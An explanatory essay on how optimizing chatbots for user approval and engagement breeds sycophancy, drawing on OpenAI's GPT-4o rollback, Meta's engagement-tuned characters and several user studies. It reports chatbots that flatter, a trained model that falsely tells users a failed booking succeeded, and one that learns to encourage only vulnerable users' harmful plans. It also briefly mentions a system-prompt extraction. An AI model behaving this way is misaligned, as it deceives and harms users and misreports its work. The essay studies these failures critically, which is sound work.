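OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A fuller, more cautious account a few days later added that the update had also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresh data, and that each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable responses. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

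A simple example shows how a useful signal can tip the balance. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 0.8 points and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w, the totals are

candid = 0.8 + 0.4w

flattering = 0.6 + 0.9w

The candid reply scores higher as long as w, the weight on users' approval, is below 0.4. If two changes each add 0.3 to w, neither alone changes which reply scores higher, but together they do, so engineers who tested them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

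Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which teams at OpenAI examined the ingredients of HH and identified one cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. The system prompt may also have contributed. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted HH's system prompt, which included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI reduced the problem before the rollback by changing the system prompt, but that does not necessarily mean the original prompt helped cause it.

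The thumbs reward is the best-supported cause, because OpenAI and its employees named it. Engineers could settle the matter by training the same model with and without that reward and measuring how often each version flatters, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

### Why did the A/B test look good?

Oddly, users in the test liked HH, but users after the launch hated it. One possible reason is that the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who are not a random sample. Most people may have liked HH all along. Another is that people may tire of flattery. A rating covers only one response, and a first compliment is pleasant, but someone who hears that every idea is brilliant soon stops believing it. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, saying it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Neither OpenAI nor the *Times* gives figures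 that would distinguish between these explanations.

The test was also unsuited to finding serious harm to a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases were reason enough to want better data, though they don't show how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway. HH was the default for only a few days, so it can't account for most of a pattern that lasted months.

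After releasing GPT-5, a less validating model, in August 2025, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update raised that share by a tenth, another 56,000 people would show such signs. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, an A/B test would need about 2.4 million users in each arm to detect that increase reliably. OpenAI had tested HH on a small number of users, and it was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress, so even a larger test would have missed such an increase.

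### How Meta trained its characters

OpenAI used users' approval to help train a model that people mostly used for information and help. Meta set out to maximize engagement with its AI characters. Users can create and share these characters, which chat with people on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of the model, starting from Llama 3.1. They tested the first seven internally or in small trials before the public launch in July 2024, then deployed the other eight between August 2024 and spring 2025.

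They compare the work to climbing a hill whose shape nobody knows. No formula connects the wording of a reply to how often people return, so the engineers had to estimate which direction was uphill, take a step and check. Each step had five parts:

1. Software sampled recent conversations, removed private or unsafe material, and discarded near-duplicates. No single character could supply more than 3% of the sample.
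2. Trained annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Their choices trained a preference model. Separate "user-signal" models learned to predict what real users would do, such as sending another message within ten minutes or giving a thumbs-up.
3. Candidate chatbots wrote several replies to each prompt, and the next version trained on the replies that the preference model scored highest. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring replies more likely.
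4. After automatic checks, Meta ran a seven-day A/B test, usually giving the new version 10% of traffic and the current one another 10%.
5. The new version's conversations supplied material for the next round.

In one A/B test, a chatbot trained on prompts from users of the latest version had 10.6% greater engagement depth than one trained on prompts from users of earlier versions.

Meta measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the share of days in the test period on which a user was active, averaged across users. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used the characters at all. Depth alone can mislead. If half the users send ten messages and half send two, depth is six. If the new version drives away everyone who sends two, depth rises to ten, an apparent gain of 67%, but breadth falls.

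### What the eight tests found

The table gives the results for the publicly deployed versions. The last two columns show how often the preference model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's, first on prompts from the public and then on prompts from Meta's testers and contractors.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
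| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The paper's summary says that seven of the eight versions raised engagement, by as much as 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Those maximums are correct, but they come from different versions: version 14 had the largest gain in breadth, and version 13 had the largest in depth. Seven versions raised breadth and seven raised depth, but only six raised both, and only four of those had statistically significant gains on both.

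These are very large effects for A/B tests, where the typical change is under 1%. If every version's gain had carried over in full to the next, the eight results would compound to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth. The true total is probably lower because of novelty effects and the winner's curse. Some of the gain also came from something other than more engaging conversation. In version 9, the ability to generate pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%, nearly all of that version's improvement.

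Even so, optimizing against Meta's preference model usually made people chat more. The model received the character's description and the conversation so far, but no separate profile of the user.

### Version 12

Version 12 was the exception. The preference model rated it highest of all the versions, choosing its replies on 70.7% of prompts from the public, but depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. This looks like the overoptimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, but with real users instead of a model standing in for them.

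Before the test, the preference model had favored version 12 only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal traffic, which was a warning. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited peculiarities of the user-traffic data instead of finding replies that people in general would enjoy. They decided to keep future win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and to treat a wide gap between the win rates on user and internal traffic as a danger sign.

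The evidence for the 65% ceiling is weak. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, but they report 68.1% for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 also exceeded 65% and did very well. The gap between the two win rates looks more useful. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But only one version clearly failed, so any rule that separates it from the rest could be a coincidence.

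Nie and colleagues say that emoji use spiked around versions 11 and 12 and that they corrected this after engagement fell, but their version-by-version figures show no spike. About 17% of version 12's replies contained an emoji, compared with 20% for version 10 and 28% for version 1. The text and the figures may be based on different sets of prompts, but Nie and colleagues do not reconcile the two.

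In a separate, more informative experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from replies before the preference model scored them, so that using emojis could not directly raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The prompts contained earlier messages with emojis, and the chatbot copied and amplified their style. Correcting a bias in the preference model may therefore not stop the same habit from growing in the chatbot.

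Both of Meta's safeguards protect the engagement metric. They would catch a version that scored well on the preference model but bored users, as version 12 did, but would miss one that kept users talking by flattering them.

### Users' reactions and annotators' choices

The main reward in Meta's training came from choices by trained annotators, and users' own reactions played a smaller part than the word "engagement" suggests. Nie and colleagues found that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore learned to favor flattery, which they compare to OpenAI's problem with GPT-4o. Users also tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and press it when they got a final answer, so the same model favored long answers over useful questions.

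After version 12, Meta used its predictions of users' reactions only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. This suggests that thumbs-ups were a poor training signal at two companies with quite different products. Meta's problem was partly caused by when people press the button, so it would exist even if nobody enjoyed flattery.

The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8. Ordinary users' engagement can't have been the main cause, because most of the increase came before the public launch, and all of it came before Meta had results from the public A/B tests of versions 8 to 15. A likelier explanation is that annotators preferred cheerful replies, although Meta was also training the characters to refuse and lecture less, which would make replies sound more positive too. A language model judged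 the sentiment, and its scores don't distinguish encouragement from flattery.

The chatbot improved in some other ways. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, and scores in mathematics and general knowledge mostly rose, though one coding score fell from 70% to 56% between versions 8 and 14. The paper reports no measure of whether users were happier, lonelier or better informed after months of talking to the characters.

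### Predicting engagement before the test

An A/B test takes a week and uses up traffic, so Meta can't test every candidate chatbot. In a later paper, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the results of A/B tests on a Meta assistant before any user had seen the new versions.

The researchers first trained a classifier on past conversations to predict whether a user would return for a new session within six hours. Each candidate chatbot then wrote the next reply in 4,832 stored conversations. The classifier scored the replies, and the researchers compared the candidate's average score with the current version's. A formula fitted to earlier A/B tests converted the difference into a predicted change in engagement. The formula also used a few other facts, including whether the candidate came from a higher or lower model tier than the chatbot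 it would replace.

Li and colleagues then froze the formula and applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The A/B tests found a significant change in 68 of them. The predictor called a change in 75 and was right about 58. Its F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, was

F1 = 2 × 58/(75 + 68) = 81.1%

It never predicted a rise in engagement when engagement significantly fell, or a fall when it significantly rose. The other 17 predictions were of changes that the A/B tests could not confirm.

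Meta's model of the average user is a weaker substitute for real users than it first appears. The classifier alone had an F1 score of only 34.3%, and it got the direction wrong in 31 of its 32 calls between models of different tiers, though never within a tier. It had learned which replies went with return visits in past conversations, and those patterns failed when the chatbot was of a different kind. Most of the correction came from adding each model's tier to the formula, which is information about the product rather than its users.

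The 78 comparisons within a single tier are a better test of what the classifier has learned about users. On these, the full predictor scored 66.7% and the classifier alone scored 63.0%, a difference that could be chance. Neither predicted an effect in the wrong direction. So a model built from pooled behavior can predict how a large population will respond to a new chatbot, but only moderately well when the chatbots are similar. Li and colleagues made their predictions before seeing the results, but chose how to analyze the results afterward.

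They also had a simulated user continue each conversation. In one set of experiments, 250 conversations extended by three turns gave better predictions than 5,000 that stopped after one reply. In a larger set, the results were too uncertain to confirm that extending conversations improved predictions.

Even a moderately good predictor lets a company consider far more variants than it has the traffic to A/B test, because the company can discard most of them without showing them to users. Li and colleagues use theirs to decide which partly trained models and system prompts to test.

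Li and colleagues warn that engagement "is not user welfare". A person may return within six hours because the assistant was useful or because its first answer didn't work, and both cases get the same label. They add that a system tuned to this measure could reward needlessly long interactions. A chatbot that greatly helps a small group might also never reach an A/B test, because it would hardly change the average. They recommend that people, not the predictor, decide whether to launch.

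### What are assistants tuned to now?

In its two papers, Meta is unusually open about aiming for engagement. It used engagement to guide the training of its characters and to judge the test results. It also uses predicted engagement to help choose which versions of its assistant to test.

OpenAI, however, said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the rollback, that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users left having done what they came for. It also said it tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, because that showed they found ChatGPT useful. Return visits are a better measure than clicks, but people also return to a chatbot that flatters them, and HH did well on this measure.

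OpenAI's commercial incentives have also conflicted with its efforts to reduce flattery. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman called a "code red" over competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he wanted to pause side projects, such as the company's video generator, for eight weeks.

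A company's growth target does not necessarily become a reward in training. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads Altman once called dystopian* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI was prioritizing engagement metrics when it tuned its models after their initial training. The article cites ChatGPT's tendency to end answers with several follow-up suggestions. This evidence is second-hand, and such suggestions can be helpful. By May 2026, OpenAI was at least partly moving away from this approach. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that the new default model avoided unnecessary follow-up questions when people asked for casual advice.

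According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told customers that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 took account of feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It also let users choose how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot should be, so one group's taste for warmth no longer has to determine everyone's default. The setting helps less when a user picks the warmest option and then takes the chatbot's praise as an honest opinion.

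OpenAI still publicly cites record numbers of daily and weekly users as a sign of success, as in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. Its accounts of the GPT-4o episode list the kinds of reward used in training but not their weights, so outsiders can't tell how much a thumbs-up counts in ChatGPT's training today. Since August 2026, however, they have been able to look up how much weight X gives a reply.

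## What do studies show that approval rewards?

When OpenAI and Meta tested chatbots on the public, they recorded what users liked and whether those users came back. Those measures can't show whether the answers improved or damaged people's judgment. Academic researchers have since measured both approval and judgment in the same people, and found that people approve of chatbots that agree with them even when the agreement worsens their judgment. The evidence that training then amplifies agreement is more mixed.

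### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

The best-known measurements come from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers gave 11 language models 3,027 requests for advice and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in all 2,000. A language model then judged whether each reply affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

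In the paper's main result, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, which is how The Decoder reports the figures for individual models. On the requests for advice, people affirmed the action 39% of the time and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%. The models also sided with 51% of the Reddit posters whom readers had blamed, and affirmed 47% of the harmful actions.

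These rates count only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model did so for 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so a chatbot that usually gave balanced answers could still have a high score. The models also date from the time of GPT-4o, and newer ones may behave differently.

In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison of chatbots with humans, arguing that highly rated comments from strangers may not represent how people talk to those they know. Meng added that humans "are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). In a reply under the same title, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single baseline is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider.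 They had chosen judges with no stake in the dispute because users often see chatbots as neutral, and they got similar results with paid online workers. It remains unknown whether a close friend would agree more or less often than a chatbot.

Meng's objection weakens the claim that chatbots flatter more than people do. It has less bearing on how flattery affects people, which Cheng and colleagues tested separately.

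### What did one conversation change?

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a reply or chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

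The table gives the effect of endorsement compared with disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
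| Intention to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who received the chatbot's endorsement were less willing to apologize or make amends, yet rated its response more highly. The effects were smallest in the experiment with real disputes, perhaps because people could compare the chatbot's opinion with their own memories. That experiment is the best guide to ordinary use, and in it endorsement reduced willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%.

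The researchers also analyzed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. A letter is closer to behavior than a rating is, but the experiments did not follow participants to see whether they reconciled with the other person.

The effects held across differences in age, gender, personality and attitudes to AI, which is consistent with flattery working through a weakness that many people share. Flattery also seems hard to notice. According to Stanford (2026), participants rated the agreeable and critical chatbots as equally objective. Those who thought their chatbot more objective were more strongly affected by its agreement.

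In the second experiment, participants who believed the reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated its answers lower than those who believed it came from a person, but its agreement swayed them just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result from 2,800 people, some of whom saw a warning above the chat that the chatbot was sycophantic.

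### Endorsement compared with what?

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral group. The one-point difference in people's belief that they were right could therefore come mostly from endorsement making them surer or from disapproval making them less sure. The ratings are similarly ambiguous, since people may dislike criticism more than they enjoy flattery. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral condition was hard to create because participants often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

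Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because blame is different from willingness to apologize, but it suggests that disapproval produced part of their effect.

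The distinction matters less to a developer who trains on approval, because the chatbot will learn to criticize less whether users reward flattery or punish criticism.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested preferences directly by having 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order, and then pick one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33% expected by chance. A company that gave everyone this chatbot would be going against the preference of the other 45.4%. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objectivity.

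In a longer experiment, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of these chatbots every other day for three weeks or used no chatbot. By the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so the effect did not depend on a growing record of the user. The effect was small, the researchers had labeled the measure exploratory in advance, and the result needs to be replicated.

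People can also give high ratings because they benefited. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, studied 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, many because therapy was too expensive or they did not want to burden their friends. The participants valued having someone to "talk" to immediately and without judgment. They also described dependence and one-sided validation, and some kept using chatbots despite knowing the risks. The study can't show how common these experiences are, because it recruited a few people who already used chatbots this way, but their accounts suggest that approval is not simply a mistake.

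### What do users reward in real conversations?

Experiments can isolate the effect of agreement, but they involve people whom researchers have asked to chat. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined ordinary use of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk of one of three things:

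- The user comes to hold false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms a theory that colleagues are spying on them.
- The user hands over moral judgments, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user hands over personal decisions or actions, such as sending a breakup message exactly as Claude wrote it.

Severe cases were rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of them. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

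Sharma and colleagues used another AI model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down over about a year. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a thumbs-up more often than average.

The ratings changed when there were signs that harm had already happened. Users who had acted on Claude's advice against their own values often said they regretted it, and these conversations got far fewer thumbs-ups than average. But conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief still got more than average. People who have come to believe something false usually don't notice the harm, so they have no reason to withdraw their approval.

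### Why did a preference model not share this taste?

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model would reward the same disempowering behavior. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit it, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used best-of-n sampling to select answers with a standard preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless ones. Increasing the number of answers to choose from did not much change the share of selected answers that were disempowering.

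Selecting harder did not make the problem clearly worse, at least for this model and these prompts. It should have if developers' preference models rewarded the same answers that users' ratings seem to reward. But the preference model did not protect against the problem either, because one that reliably gave such answers low scores would have made them rarer.

The two results may differ because a preference model compares answers to the same message, whereas thumbs-up rates compare different people having different conversations. Suppose people who seek validation approve of 85% of conversations and everyone else approves of 70%, whatever the chatbot says. If validation seekers have 80% of the validating conversations and 20% of the candid ones, the validating conversations will get 82% approval and the candid ones 73%. Validation then appears to raise approval by nine points, although it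 doesn't affect anyone's ratings. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so generous ratings for chats about relationships can't be the only explanation, but people who discuss the same subject can still differ in how generously they rate.

The standards differ too. Users, when they press a feedback button at all, rate how the conversation felt. Developers can tell paid raters to look for honesty and harm, or generate comparisons from written principles. A rater following such instructions may reject a reply that confirms a conspiracy theory, even if a user who believes it would love the reply.

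An unchanged average can also hide opposite tendencies. Suppose half the answers to every prompt are disempowering. If the preference model's scores are unrelated to this quality, the highest-scored of eight answers will be disempowering 50% of the time. But if it scores disempowering answers well above the others on half the prompts and well below them on the other half, the rates will be about 99.6% and 0.4%, which also average 50%. Shapira and colleagues found a split of this kind when they measured agreement with factual mistakes. Sharma and colleagues say their model sometimes scored disempowering answers higher, so some mixture is likely. They also warn that the AI model grading the answers was inconsistent, which would make any real trend harder to detect.

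Raw ratings therefore look like the riskier training signal. Meta reached a similar view when it stopped using predicted user reactions as a direct reward for its AI characters.

### Is it agreement or style that wins?

If training on approval works like A/B testing, it should first exploit features that raters can see at a glance, such as warmth, confidence, length and formatting. The evidence differs by feature.

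In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, half of the 804 participants read a reply in a friendly, human-like style and half read one in a neutral, machine-like style. Endorsement raised participants' ratings of the reply's quality and their intention to return, but style had no detectable effect on either. A friendly tone may still come with more agreement. Vecchione and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which training models to be warm made them substantially more sycophantic, especially when users revealed that they were vulnerable.

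Confidence seems to be persuasive. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt that the sycophantic chatbot gave them more certainty than the neutral one (by 0.39 standard deviations), although they rated its practical information no better. Sharma and colleagues found that false precision, such as an exact prediction about something nobody can know, was the second most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs. They did not report separate approval rates for it, so we can't tell from their data whether users rewarded the precision itself.

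The most direct evidence about confidence and human raters comes from a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). In that study, reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators that wrong answers to factual and programming questions were right.

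The evidence on length and formatting comes from training, because Ibrahim and colleagues gave their chatbots identical instructions about format. Meta's thumbs-up model favored long answers, Meta's characters came to use more emojis, and the smaller models that Rafailov and colleagues trained relied more on length. These results don't prove that people like length for its own sake, since a longer answer may contain more information. To separate the two, researchers would have to pad an answer without adding information and see whether its ratings rose.

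By 2022 and 2023, researchers had linked models' tendency to agree with users to human feedback, but they could not tell how much of it came from that feedback and how much from pretraining text. This is still partly unresolved. People clearly favor a chatbot that takes their side in a personal dispute. Preference models are less consistent when a user makes a factual error, and in tests by Shapira and colleagues they usually favored the correction. This fits the expectation that sycophancy is worst where answers are hard to check.

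### What happens when a chatbot trains on users' reactions?

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on users' approval to see how extreme its behavior would become, which none of the experiments on people did. They simulated the users because the training could hurt real ones. A language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The training software made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with the new version of the chatbot. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training.

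The chatbot developed harmful habits within a few rounds. In one setting, it tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user could not see the error. Users disliked hearing about the failure, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users said they were tempted. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behavior.

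At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. To make the therapy-style setting more realistic, the researchers then had only some users reward it. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognize them from the conversation. It encouraged their harmful plans and behaved well with everyone else.

A calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose ordinary users give a candid reply 0.8 points and a harmful one 0.2, while vulnerable users give the candid reply 0.5 and the harmful one 1.

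| What the chatbot does | Average rating with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone the harmful reply | 0.216 |
| Gives everyone the candid reply | 0.794 |
| Gives only vulnerable users the harmful reply | 0.804 |

A simple headline test shows the winner to everyone, so a version that appeals to only 2% of readers would lose. A chatbot can answer each person differently, so it can exploit a small group without losing the approval of the rest. Although training pools everyone's ratings, the resulting behavior may target particular users.

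Williams and colleagues point out that a model has less scope to target individual paid raters, because it usually has no information about who will grade it. It can learn only tactics that work on raters on average, which makes population-level manipulation the main danger. Raters who hold their own conversations with the chatbot are an exception, because their messages give the model clues about them.

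The usual tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not catch the problem. Scores often barely changed after training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, they did not differ from the original model's. Good averages could therefore hide harm to a minority, as predicted, although the minority here was artificial. The researchers had a language model invent people who were gullible or too dependent on their chatbot therapist, and wrote the rules for how these people gave ratings.

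### Competing for simulated customers and voters

In the tests by Williams and colleagues, users rated one chatbot at a time. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models compete for an audience, as headlines do in publishers' tests. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for real political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions. The researchers trained each model on the versions that most of these simulated people preferred. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the audience's reasons.

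Training mostly helped the models win. The Llama model's sales pitches beat those of its untrained version up to 56.3% of the time, and the Qwen model's social media posts did so up to 57.5% of the time. GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of problem, including false product claims and disinformation. The problem became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. The exception was disinformation in the Llama model's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%.

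The relative increases are more dramatic than the absolute ones. El and Zou's largest figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, means that disinformation went from 1.7% to 4.8% of the Qwen model's posts. In a test set of 1,024 news stories, that is a substantial change, from roughly 17 posts before training to 49 after. But the 14.0% rise in deceptive sales pitches was from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance.

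The paper's summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, even though the first result came from the Llama model and the second from the Qwen model. The Qwen model's sales pitches became more deceptive but won hardly more often than before. Some of the change may therefore come from retraining a model on its own writing, regardless of what the audience chooses. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would test this.

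El and Zou checked part of the simulation against real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Training on simulated customers therefore made the model's pitches more appealing to people too. The check doesn't show that people were responding to false claims, because the trained model's pitches may have been better written in other ways.

Simulated people are most useful for showing what training will do if an audience has a given weakness. They can't show how many real people have that weakness or how strongly it affects them. The language model simulating the audience may also have preferences that differ from people's, and a chatbot can learn to satisfy those instead. Research on the accuracy of such simulations is divided. El and Zou cite a study in which GPT-4's predictions of survey experiment results correlated at 0.85 with the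 real ones, along with several papers warning that simulated people misrepresent human behavior.

### Do people keep liking what they keep wanting?

Most approval data record a reaction to one answer or one conversation. Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure something gives, from "wanting", the urge to have more of it. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, as when someone keeps checking a phone without enjoying it.

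In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether this happens with chatbots that seek a relationship with the user. They found a pattern in the internal activity of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that corresponded to this behavior, which included expressing emotion and showing interest in the user. By adding or subtracting the pattern at different strengths, they made five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

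At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the others more. They never rated the relationship-seeking versions significantly more helpful. A developer who relied on first impressions would have picked the version that people still preferred a month later, but greatly overestimated the strength of that preference.

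Wanting changed differently from liking. Participants felt sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended (by 6 points on average), and this sadness grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. About 23% of all participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, an estimated one more person would show this pattern. Four weeks with the relationship-seeking versions did not detectably improve emotional or social health.

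The evidence for liking is stronger than the evidence for wanting. Sadness grew mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations, so the increase may partly reflect an ordinary goodbye. When participants could spend extra time on a farewell message, 44% did, but the rate was about the same overall for the relationship-seeking and cold versions.

Engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of friendliness and fell when the chatbot became too intense. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat below that peak, and that models had been growing more relationship-seeking each year. A company that kept the most engaging version after each A/B test would probably end up near the peak, where people also became most attached.

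The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that flattery loses its appeal more slowly than friendliness does. Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks passed, and this feeling grew faster than with the neutral one. GPT-4o's problem was flattery, so fading appeal may not explain why users liked the update in a short test and complained after its launch. The researchers scheduled the conversations in both long experiments, so neither shows whether people who had tired of a chatbot would have stopped using it.

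## Does it matter whether the system knows the individual?

The flattering chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment used only the current conversation and habits that work on most people. Other systems fit the message to the person, using facts such as age, party or personality. Political campaigners call this microtargeting. It caused alarm after the 2016 US election, when the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to aim messages at voters. How much that alarm is justified depends on how much personal data add to the effect of a message that already works well on average.

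### Choosing an ad by party

In 2022, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted ads, in experiments that MIT News' *Study* describes. They first showed more than 23,000 people video ads supporting either an immigration bill or a universal basic income. They used the responses to train a model to pick the ad most likely to persuade someone with given traits. In a second round, more than 5,000 people saw a random ad, the ad that had done best overall, or one the model had picked using between one and four traits.

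Choosing each person's ad by a single trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the ad that was best overall. Using more traits brought no further gain. The advantage varied a good deal between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign.

Picking an ad by a viewer's party is like running a headline test separately for each party. It requires one fact about each viewer and thousands of other people's responses. Similarly, sorting readers into five groups captured nearly all of the gain that Yahoo's contextual bandit got from personal data.

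### Messages written for one reader

A language model can write a new message for each reader. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) built software that put people's survey answers into a GPT-4 prompt while they were still taking the survey, and tested it on 8,587 people. Some read a message tailored to between one and nine of their traits, some read one tailored to traits they did not have, and some read an untailored message. The table shows how far each type of message moved support for a policy, in percentage points, compared with a control group.

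| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to wrong traits | Untailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
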